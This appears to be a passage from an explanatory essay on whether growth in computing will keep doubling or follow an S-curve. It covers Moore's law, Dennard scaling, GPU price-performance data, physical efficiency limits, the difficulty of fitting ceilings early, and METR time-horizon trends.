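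The case for expecting successor technologies is stronger in computing than in transport. A digital circuit can shrink because it only has to distinguish yes from no. Brooks compares this to asking whether there is a pile of sand on a table, which people can still answer after half the sand is removed, and then half of the rest. A battery cannot shrink in the same way, because storing a given amount of energy takes a certain amount of matter. Moore made the same exception in 1965 for components that store energy. The number of components on a chip also grows faster than the precision needed to make them, because a chip is flat and components half as wide fit four to the same space. Over 25 doublings of that number, manufacturing has to become about 5,800 times more precise, while the chip comes to hold 33 million times as many components.

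Advances in computing also help produce further advances. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of the next generation's design.

Some optimists add that growth has to happen in chips, complete systems and markets at once. A faster chip achieves little if the computer's memory cannot keep up, if programs don't use the extra speed or if few people buy the computer. The market also has to grow fast enough to pay for new chip factories, whose cost doubles about every four years under a rule of thumb known as Rock's law. Sales of any single product follow an S-curve, eventually levelling off as new customers run out, so companies try to move to the next product while sales of the old one are still climbing.

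Shared expectations made these moves easier to time. Brooks describes how makers of memory chips knew from Moore's law when buyers would expect the next size, and had samples ready in time for engineers to design new machines around them. The makers even agreed on when the pace should slow a little. This helps explain why growth was so regular while everyone was improving the same technology. Shared expectations are less helpful at the end of that technology, when companies may disagree about what comes next.

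Because the levels depend on each other, a failure at one can also hold back the others. In the mid-1980s Intel had developed a leading one-megabit memory chip, but estimated that it would need $400 million of new facilities to win a significant share of the market. Nobody was making money from memory at the time, so Intel left the business. Competitors carried on, and memory chips kept improving. The argument from technology jumps therefore depends only on someone finding the next investment worthwhile, not on any particular company surviving.

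### Faster chips without faster clocks

The hardest test of this view since Moore's forecasts came when smaller transistors stopped making processors run faster. For about 30 years, chip makers had relied on Dennard scaling, a method that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. It let them shrink transistors without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to:

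C × V² × f

Here C is the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, the capacitance falls to 0.7. The designer lowers the voltage to 0.7 as well and raises the frequency by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Power per transistor then falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, which is 0.49. The area of each transistor also falls to 0.49, so power per unit of area stays the same. A chip of the same size then holds twice as many transistors, each switching about 40% faster, and gives off no more heat. Moore had already written in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area.

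The method depends on lowering the voltage with each generation, and by the mid-2000s chip makers could hardly lower it further. A transistor switches off when its voltage falls below a threshold. A lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold, and as the threshold falls, the current that leaks through switched-off transistors rises steeply. If the voltage stays fixed, then by the same calculation power per unit of area doubles with each generation, which is why clock speeds levelled off. Even with no increase in clock frequency, power per unit of area rises about 1.4-fold.

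The gain from putting several processors on each chip instead depends on the program. If a share p of the work has to happen in sequence, n processors speed up a fixed task by:

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If 10% of the work must be done in sequence, 16 processors finish a task 6.4 times as fast as one, and adding more can never make the speedup greater than 10. John Gustafson later pointed out that people with more processors often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. If the parallel part of the work grows with the number of processors, n processors do p + (1 − p) × n times as much work as one in the same time, or 14.5 times as much in this example. Neural networks suit parallel machines because most of the multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another.

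Total operations per second therefore kept growing, which supports the optimists. But the speed at which a processor runs a single sequence of steps, which had grown with clock speed, never returned to its old trend. Programs that could not be divided up gained little from the change. The parallel chips also used the same silicon transistors as before, so they were a new way to use integrated circuits rather than a sixth technology to follow Kurzweil's five.

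### Which quantity kept doubling

That shift from clock speed to total operations illustrates an objection older than the end of Dennard scaling. Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the law appeared to survive because people kept changing its meaning. In 1965 it was about components on the cheapest chips, and in 1975 about components on the most complex ones. By the 1980s people described it as a doubling of transistors every 18 months. Moore rejected that figure, the most popular one, saying "I never said 18 months." In the 1990s people applied the law to processor power and then to the computing power available at a fixed cost. Each of these versions needs its own evidence.

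Tuomi also denies that the forecast for 1975 came true. Moore's example for that year was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. He plotted it at about 32,000 components but counted it as about 64,000 in his calculations. Intel sold the chip for only a few months, so it was probably not the cheapest design either. Still, 32,000 components is only one doubling short of the forecast, which makes the doubling time since 1965 about 13 months instead of 12. The forecast was close for the most complex memory chips but far too high for processors of the same period, such as Intel's 8080, which had 4,500 transistors.

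The later record is just as uneven. Tuomi finds that transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, every 33 months in the years after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Growth then sped up again, largely because Intel began to put memory, which is much denser, on the same chip as the processor. Chart-makers also have to choose dates, and can place the 16-kilobit memory chip in 1976, when it became available, or in 1983, based on sales.

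Tuomi is right that growth has been irregular and that the 18-month rule is false, but he goes too far in saying that the law was never valid. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months, which is very close to Moore's revised rate, though the agreement is partly due to the added memory. Mollick (2006) also finds that the law's actual performance doesn't match the praise it receives, noting that Moore revised his prediction after only ten years.

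*It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) uses this objection to defend the law. It argues that the law cannot end and only takes new forms, because its meaning changes with the industry. But if supporters may choose a new quantity whenever the old one stops doubling, no measurement can count against the law, and it no longer predicts anything.

Kurzweil has a better answer to critics such as Tuomi, because his argument doesn't depend on Moore's law, which covers only the fifth of his technologies. He tracks price-performance, which means the same thing for a relay as for a transistor. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar charge, asking whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curve. Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, and asked whether anyone could imagine a device from 1901, or even 1995, that could compete with those of 2001.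 The comparison shows that computing had improved enormously, but it doesn't show that the doubling time was constant.

A fixed measure also matters for today's chips. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (graphics processors, which do most AI work) contains two pieces of processor silicon, so performance per GPU rose partly because each one has more silicon. Price-performance accounts for this because the buyer pays for both pieces.

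### What a dollar buys

The price-performance of computing is still improving quickly, though in bursts. The first three rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, which covers 470 GPU models. The other rows come from a newer analysis, in which Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars.

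| Chips | Period | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Top GPUs at each date | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years |
| GPUs typical of machine-learning research | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years |
| AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| AI chips sold, flat period | 2023 to mid-2024 | about 12 years |
| AI chips sold, Blackwell period | mid-2024 to end of 2025 | about 1 year |

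Price-performance grew an estimated 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and Epoch AI still gave this as the current rate in November 2026. But it grew at that rate in hardly any quarter. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Calculating growth from the first and last quarters alone gives about 40% a year.

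The burst was probably ending by late 2025. In the last quarter of that year, Blackwell chips accounted for nearly 80% of the spending that Epoch AI tracks, so little spending was left to shift to them. Average price-performance, weighted by spending, improved only 2% or 3% over the previous quarter. Another flat period until the next generation arrives would fit the optimists' picture of successive S-curves on a small scale, but, as with chip sales, a permanent slowdown would look the same at first.

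The newer rate is faster than the older ones, but this doesn't show that progress has sped up. Manufacturers have increasingly designed chips for the short numbers that AI uses. The analysis of AI chips includes this improvement because it multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the length of the numbers, while a 32-bit measure such as Our World in Data's leaves it out. Profit margins also affect the result. Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar of the chips bought in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays to have it made, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, price-performance would rise without any advance in technology.

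None of these rates matches the most optimistic reading of Kurzweil's charts, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, fits such a curve to the data since 1900, which implies that price-performance should now double about every 0.93 years. AI chips came close to that pace only while buyers were switching to Blackwell, and their average doubling time is nearly twice as long.

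Kurzweil's forecast of the next technology has been somewhat more accurate. In about 2001, he expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits in 10 to 15 years and three-dimensional computing to replace them. Flat chips did become much harder to improve in that period. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but the processors beside them are still mostly flat. Three-dimensional designs have therefore extended the fifth technology without replacing it.

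### Physical limits and research effort

Physics limits some of these quantities. The lines on the 1975 chip in Moore's analysis were 5 micrometres wide, about 9,000 times the distance at which the crystal structure of silicon repeats. A width can halve only about 13 times before it reaches that distance. Each halving quadruples the number of components that fit in a given area, so 13 halvings allow 26 doublings of that number. At one doubling every two years, chip makers who relied on finer lines alone would reach this limit in about 2027.

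The limit on energy is further away. Landauer's principle sets the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the result is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, puts the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But an operation on 16-bit numbers involves many bits. If it had to erase 1,000 of them, the gap would be a factor of 250,000, or 18 doublings. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing that gap would take about 37 years. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go below the bound, but nobody has built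 a competitive one.

Conventional chips will probably stop well short of Landauer's bound, because they lose energy in their wires and through leakage, and because a transistor that switched with so little energy would make too many errors. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the losses from switching, wiring and leakage in CMOS, the design that nearly all current chips use. Their central estimate of the limit is about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. Reaching it would take between seven and eight doublings, or about 16 years if efficiency grows 40% a year.

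This late-stage claim can be tested because it includes a figure for the ceiling. The ceiling applies only to operations per joule in one kind of chip. Price-performance could keep rising after chips reach it if manufacturing became cheaper, and installed capacity could keep rising if companies built more chips and power stations. But if the estimate is about right, energy efficiency can stay on its trend only if a successor to conventional chips is ready by around 2040. Because a new technology takes a long time to catch up with an established one, a serious candidate should be attracting large investments well before then.

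Each doubling has also required more work than the last. Tuomi quotes a 1979 article in which Moore warned that the hours needed to design chips were growing exponentially. With wages rising too, the cost of design was doubling every two years and overtaking the cost of manufacturing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured the same trend over a longer period in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, and found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

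An 18-fold rise over about 21 doublings means each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. Steady exponential growth in chips has therefore depended on exponential growth in the number of people working on them. If that number stopped growing and the relationship stayed the same, each doubling would take about 14% longer than the last, and after five doublings the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about four. Chips would keep improving, but more and more slowly, even if they were not close to a physical limit.

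## The view that growth follows an S-curve, and whether the ceiling shows in advance

Growth in computing uses up research effort, electricity, silicon, factory space and money, and the supply of each is finite. People who expect an S-curve therefore hold that a forecaster who extends an exponential without saying where it ends has an incomplete model.

Simple arithmetic supports the view that exponential growth must end. If sales of AI computing capacity grew 2.5× a year for a century, quarterly sales would be about 10⁴⁰ times what they are now, which no gain in efficiency could make possible. A higher ceiling wouldn't postpone the end for long. Multiplying the ceiling by a thousand adds only ten doublings, which take about seven and a half years at 9 months each, or a little over four years at 5.2 months each.

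The argument proves that growth must end, but not that it will slow gradually first, just as a car doesn't slow down as its tank empties. Growth slows early only if a shortage starts to matter while much of the resource is left, for example because new customers become harder to find or the remaining sites for power stations cost more. This often happens in markets and in biology. The S-curve view has practical appeal because a gradual slowdown would give warning of the ceiling.

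### Six pulses in chip density

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for such bends in the history of the microchip. They measured transistors per square millimetre because chips have also become larger, their area doubling about every 8.3 years, so a count of transistors per chip mixes miniaturisation with size. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the densest product, at first from Fairchild, Moore's company before Intel, and later from Intel.

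They compared exponential growth with a sum of logistic curves, each with its own ceiling K, growth rate r and midpoint τ:

density(t) = K₁ / (1 + e^(−r₁(t − τ₁))) + K₂ / (1 + e^(−r₂(t − τ₂))) + …

Each term is a pulse of growth that takes ln 81 / r years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, because the ratio of the used part to the unused part grows by a factor of 81, from 1/9 to 9. The researchers chose between the models using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc). Lower scores are better, as with the BIC.

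| Model of transistor density | Fitted values | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with one change of rate | Doubling every 17 months, then every 33 months from 1973 | −26 |
| Two logistic pulses | Midpoints in 1979 and 2008, each 9.5 years from 10% to 90% | −40 |
| Six logistic pulses | Midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008 | −46 |

In the six-pulse model, density typically rose about tenfold in around six years and then hardly changed for at least three years. The exponential model fitted poorly and erred systematically, with every data point since 1999 above its line.

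This is good evidence that density grew in steps, but weaker evidence that each step was a technology reaching saturation. To find starting values for the pulses, Burg and Ausubel used an algorithm that searched for steep rises followed by nearly flat stretches of at least four years, which favoured plateaus. As they note, chip makers also introduce new manufacturing processes every few years and sell the resulting products in between. This alone would make the yearly record climb in steps. Their exponential model also allowed only one change of rate, and a second change around 1999 might have closed much of the gap.

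Forecasting from these pulses is risky, because a forecaster could identify one pulse's ceiling correctly and still greatly underestimate later density. The third pulse levelled off at about 2,800 transistors per square millimetre in the 1980s, but by 2013 density was about 3,000 times as high. Five of the six pulses were followed by one with a higher ceiling, much as in Kurzweil's cascade of technologies.

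Burg and Ausubel then fitted one more S-curve through the midpoints of the six pulses, a step they call a "speculative leap". The curve suggests that density will saturate after one or possibly two more pulses. At tenfold per pulse, that would leave three to seven doublings after 2013, so the projection puts density at a late stage of growth and gives a numerical ceiling. Part of this growth has already happened. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre, roughly ten times the ceiling of the sixth pulse. The comparison is loose because the H100 is a different kind of chip from a different manufacturer, but if the projection is right, at most about one more pulse remains. The projection rests on six points, and such points can locate a ceiling only if they reach far enough up the curve.

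### How little a distant ceiling shows

A logistic curve slows in proportion to the share of its ceiling already used, so a distant ceiling has almost no effect on growth. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, so the logarithmic growth rate could be 14% lower or 11% higher than the central estimate. The table gives rough growth factors at different distances from a ceiling, for a quantity that would grow 5× a year without one.

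| Doublings left | Share of ceiling reached | Annual growth factor at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 3% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 6% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.2 |

With three doublings left, growth would still be inside Epoch AI's interval. A ceiling at that distance or further would therefore hardly show.

An analyst would see even less slowing than the table suggests, because the table gives the growth rate at one moment, while Epoch AI's figure is an average over several years. In nearly all of those years, the quantity would have been much further from its ceiling. Over six years of data, a ceiling three doublings away would lower the fitted average by only about 1%. The level of the curve is no more useful. A logistic curve falls below its initial exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at the inflection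 point, halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below. OpenAI accepted errors of that size, a factor of two, in its estimates for individual models.

The warning would also be short. On an S-curve that starts out growing 5× a year, a quantity goes from one-eighth of its ceiling to half of it in less than 15 months. Epoch AI counts a change in trend only if there are at least ten models on each side of it, so training compute could be much of the way through the bend before there was enough data to confirm it.

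Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), explain why better statistics cannot reveal the ceiling from early data. Those data contain much information about the growth rate but very little about whatever will eventually slow it. Once the curve has passed its inflection point, new data pin down the ceiling but add little about the original growth rate.

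The logistic curve is a favourable case because it slows a little from the start, so three perfectly accurate measurements would be enough to find its ceiling. Other S-curves give no early sign of their ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues construct one that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Until the first of them slows, versions with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical, and even an unlimited number of perfect measurements could not distinguish them. An analyst who assumes a logistic curve will still get a definite ceiling from such data, but only because of that assumption.

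They also ran a simulation, in which they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy readings. The true ceiling was 1, and the curve had reached 27% of it by the last reading. Over 500 repetitions the estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. But they had built in the assumption that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Nobody can supply such a range for computing capacity. They also warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

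Fitted S-curves also tend to put the ceiling too low, because they place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast, which implies a ceiling of about twice the current level. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection date kept moving later as the forecasting date did, until the actual inflection point arrived. Sandberg and colleagues therefore advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will meet resistance early.

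Theodore Modis, a longtime practitioner of logistic forecasting, proposed a partial remedy in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). As Sandberg and colleagues describe it, the forecaster fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling. This is usually the fit that gives most weight to recent points, which contain most of the information about the bend. The rule makes sense as a correction for ceilings that are too low, but it cannot help if even the latest points are too early to show any slowing, because every fit then depends on noise.

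### Epidemics

Forecasts made before the turning point have often failed even for epidemics, which should be easier to forecast than computing. The size of the population caps the number of cases, researchers understand how infection spreads, and new figures arrive every day or week. A paper published in July 2020 used a logistic model and machine learning to predict that COVID-19 would peak in late October and infect 14.12 million people worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021, the number of cases was already at least ten times as high.

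In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) added confinement to a standard model that divides people into susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead). With suitable settings, such models can fit past case numbers very well and still forecast badly. Castro and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate with certainty when infections will start to decline until the decline has begun, or when the epidemic will end even after that. Exponential growth magnifies small uncertainties, and an intervention such as a lockdown can change the epidemic's course while forecasters are still estimating it.

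Zhao, Musa and colleagues (2019), in *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, fitted three S-curves to weekly Zika cases from eight Brazilian states in 2015 and 2016: the logistic curve, the Gompertz curve and the Richards curve, which has an extra parameter for asymmetry. To see what a forecaster would have concluded at each date, they removed the final weeks one at a time and repeated the fit. The estimated final size of the epidemic settled near its eventual value only once the data extended just past the turning point.

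Their test may make early forecasting look better than it is, because they stopped shortening the data once a fit failed or became too uncertain to be useful. Even the complete data left some doubt about the ceiling. For the state of Mato Grosso, the logistic curve gave a final size of about 17,200 cases and the Gompertz curve about 19,800, 15% more, though each curve explained more than 99.7% of the variation in the data. For Bahia, the three curves' estimates of the turning point ranged from 20 February to 13 March.

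An outbreak can also start growing again after it has levelled off, as SARS did in the Toronto area in 2003. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reports that its method could detect the first slowdown in that outbreak 10 days after it occurred, the renewed growth 5 days after it began, and the second slowdown 7 days after it occurred. A ceiling fitted to the first phase would have described that phase but missed the second, as happened with each of the early pulses in chip density.

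Some forecasts do succeed. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes a forecast, finished on 10 April 2022, that correctly put the turning point on 13 April. But the forecast was made only three days ahead, when the city was already under lockdown and the outbreak was close to its peak.

Computing has no known equivalent of the susceptible population in an epidemic. Its data are also worse, because they come quarterly or yearly instead of daily, and developers keep many of them secret.

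### A sigmoid fitted to AI capabilities

A recent attempt to find a bend in AI progress tests the same method on capability instead of compute. It uses data from METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and that any inflection point on a fitted sigmoid lay far in the future.

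In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed both findings. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 models, each among the most capable at its release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published in February 2026.

They also offered a reason for growth to have looked exponential. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason through a problem step by step before they answer. Ge and colleagues treat this as a second technology that multiplies the capability of the underlying "base" model:

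horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Base capabilities and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When the model is fitted to METR's results, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base capabilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base capabilities were already levelling off while gains in reasoning kept the total rising. The projected curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

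The same paper proves that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, and that each component then reduces the growth rate by its share as it levels off. With four equal components, the rate falls from four units to three, two, one and zero. Steady exponential growth therefore needs new components to keep arriving, which the optimists about hardware also assume.

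The statistical support for the simple sigmoid is weaker than it looks. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the error was measured on the horizons themselves. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve on that scale, whereas METR fitted a line to the logarithms. On the unlogged scale, the few longest horizons almost entirely determine the score. A 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, which adds 144 to the sum of squares, while predicting zero for GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes adds only 16. The inflection date therefore depends mostly on a few models from 2025, all near the end of the data, where fitted sigmoids tend to put the inflection anyway. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to. They say that a plateau and continued exponential growth are both plausible.

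METR's later measurements count heavily against the simple sigmoid. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed inflection. A simple sigmoid's inflection is at half its ceiling, so the curve should level off at about seven hours or less. METR then measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added to its chart in May.

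These measurements are a weaker test of the two-technology model. Its projection was almost the same as METR's exponential until July 2026, and METR's chart ends in May with Claude Mythos Preview, before the two diverge. The Mythos figure is above both projections, because doubling every seven months from GPT-5 would have given only about seven hours by March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos. This shows that progress had been faster than projected, but not whether it has since begun to level off.

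The longest measurements are also the least reliable. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. METR (2026) had already cautioned in January that its error bars usually span a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That single result fits either a plateau or very rapid growth. The sigmoid's ceiling becomes implausible only when several models measure well above seven hours.

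METR's data cannot settle the shape of the curve either. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the data, including one that levels off. All four fitted equally well but gave different forecasts. For the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years, the steady trend gave a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033, and an accelerating one gave July 2028 to March 2032.

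Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also question what a given increase in the time horizon means. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

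Their estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach did, mainly for systems from the GPT-4 period with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same estimates, so the correction does not restore the case for a sigmoid. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they rescaled and plotted their direct estimate of each system's ability, it matched METR's published trend almost exactly.

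An S-curve in time horizons could come from the choice of tasks, without any saturation of AI capabilities. In their model, a steady rise in ability produces exponential growth in the time horizon only because difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time tasks take humans. If difficulty rose more steeply for tasks longer than a day, horizons would level off even though ability kept improving at the same pace. If there were another stretch where difficulty stayed flat as tasks got longer, horizons would rise sharply with little improvement in ability.

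### Bends called too early

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lists examples of forecasters predicting too early that a trend would level off. His first is the forecast by Ge and colleagues. The second is the solar forecasts in the World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's annual report, which repeatedly showed new installations levelling off while solar power kept growing. The third is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing at about the time each projection was made. In all three cases the forecasters were right that the trend could not last forever, but they had no good evidence for when it would change. For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander's default is Lindy's law, under which the trend should last about as long again as it already has.

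Predictions of "peak oil" belong on the same list. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues document that forecasters have since announced an imminent world peak many times, while production has kept rising. Oil is a harder case for the S-curve view than solar power, because the amount in the ground is finite and the forecasters had plenty of data. US production did peak in 1970, as Hubbert forecast, but shale drilling later carried it past that level, so the peak he dated correctly ended only one period of growth.

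These examples do not show how often such forecasts fail, because Alexander chose cases that went wrong. A critic of the optimists could compile a similar list of exponentials that people extended too far, including clock speed.

People who hold the S-curve view reply that growth can still level off even if forecasters get the date wrong. A birth rate cannot fall below zero, and Alexander himself notes that South Korea's decline may have ended last year. They add that it is also a mistake to forecast a trend without an end, even if the mistake takes longer to show. An investor who borrows on the assumption that growth will continue loses money when it stops, whether or not anyone predicted when.

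The reply is correct, but if no missed date can count against the view, no date can count in its favour. The view then has the same weakness as a Moore's law that is redefined whenever a trend breaks. "Growth will end" is compatible with a ceiling two doublings away or forty. A forecaster can extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart over a stated period without claiming anything about the distant future. But a forecaster who draws an S-curve with the present at its midpoint is making a strong claim about the next few years, usually with no evidence except the curve's shape.

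The S-curve view becomes useful when the ceiling is estimated from evidence other than the curve itself. Moore did this in 1975, when he worked out how much wasted space was left on a chip, and so did the researchers who added up the energy losses in conventional transistors. Such an estimate doesn't have to be precise. A tenfold error in the ceiling is only 3.3 doublings, which shifts the predicted date of the slowdown by about 17 months if the quantity doubles every 5.2 months, and by two and a half years if it doubles every nine. By contrast, a curve fitted to data from before the bend cannot rule out ceilings that differ by a factor of thousands. To estimate the ceiling for computing independently of the curve, a forecaster has to identify the input that will run short, estimate how much of it there is, and work out how much computation each unit can support.

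## The view that only a few doublings remain, and whether compute fills anything

Some people who expect computing to reach a ceiling say it is close. They usually compare computing to something that fills up, such as a pond, a bottle or a chessboard. The arithmetic in these comparisons is correct, and it explains why a limit can seem far away until shortly before growth reaches it. The arithmetic applies to compute only if compute is filling something of known size.

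### The pond, the bottle and the chessboard

*The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, describes a pond with a lily that doubles in size every day and would cover the water in 30 days. The owner decides not to cut it back until it covers half the pond. That happens on the 29th day, which leaves one day to act. The next chapter applies the same reasoning to minerals. At the 1970 rate of mining, the world's known chromium would have lasted about 420 years. With consumption growing 2.6% a year, it would have lasted only 95 years, and five times as much chromium would have lasted 154.

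In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the physicist Albert Bartlett (1978) imagines a single bacterium that starts dividing in a bottle at 11:00. The population doubles every minute and fills the bottle at noon. The bottle is only 3% full at 11:55, when there would seem to be little cause for concern, and half full at 11:59. The bacteria then find three more bottles, which quadruples the available space, but they fill all four by 12:02.

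Bartlett also applied the bottle analogy to his home town of Boulder, Colorado. Someone had written to a local newspaper that population growth was no problem there because the valley had 15 times as much open space as developed land. With one-sixteenth of its land developed, the valley was four doublings from full, so Bartlett put the time in Boulder at four minutes to noon.

In the chessboard story, the inventor of chess asks his ruler for one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square after that. In *Turing's Prophecy*, a talk he first gave in 1995, Kurzweil (2001) points out that the first 32 squares take only about 4 billion grains, the crop of a modest field. All 64 squares would take 18 million trillion grains, which would require rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. Kurzweil counted about 32 doublings in computer performance since the relay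 machines of the early 1940s, so he placed 1995 at the middle of the board.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012), in *Race Against The Machine*, used the same image to explain why driverless cars and good machine translation had arrived so suddenly. They expected the pace of doubling to continue for at least another decade, and each doubling to open up more uses than the last. ThinkProgress' *The Back Half Of The Chessboard* likewise predicted that the next twenty years would bring far larger changes than the previous twenty. So a writer who puts computing on the second half of the board may mean that its effects are about to grow, which is almost the opposite of what Bartlett meant by 11:55.

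Even this hopeful version depends on continued growth. In *The Perils of Extrapolation*, Frase (2011) wrote that the weakest part of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's case is the belief that Moore's law can be extended indefinitely.

Toback applied the bottle analogy to AI in April 2026. He supposes that AI development is at 11:55, when the world still looks 97% empty of "Super Intelligence", and concludes that only a few doublings remain before "a total saturation of the environment". He names public training text and electricity as resources that could run out. He says that training compute doubles every 3.4 months and credits Epoch AI, but the figure is OpenAI's 2018 estimate, which he includes in his references. Five doublings take 17 months at that rate and 26 months at Epoch AI's current estimate of 5.2 months. Using the current estimate moves Toback's noon from about September 2027 to about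 June 2028, so the outdated figure is not the main weakness of his argument.

### Calculating the time that remains

If a quantity of size x doubles every T months and cannot exceed K, the time until it reaches K is:

time remaining = T × log₂(K / x)

The number of doublings left before x reaches K is log₂(K/x). At 11:55 the bottle can hold 32 times as many bacteria as it contains, and log₂ 32 is 5, so at one doubling per minute it will be full in five minutes. Adding three more bottles quadruples K, which adds log₂ 4, or two doublings, so the new bottles last only two minutes.

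Bartlett published an equivalent formula for mines and oil fields, where the usual data are the amount still in the ground and the amount people extract each year:

time remaining = (1 / k) × ln(k × R / r₀ + 1)

R is the remaining resource, r₀ is current yearly use and k is the continuous growth rate of that use. If use has always grown at rate k, the total extracted so far is r₀ / k. If we call that total x and replace R with K − x, the expression inside the logarithm becomes K / x, and the two formulas are the same.

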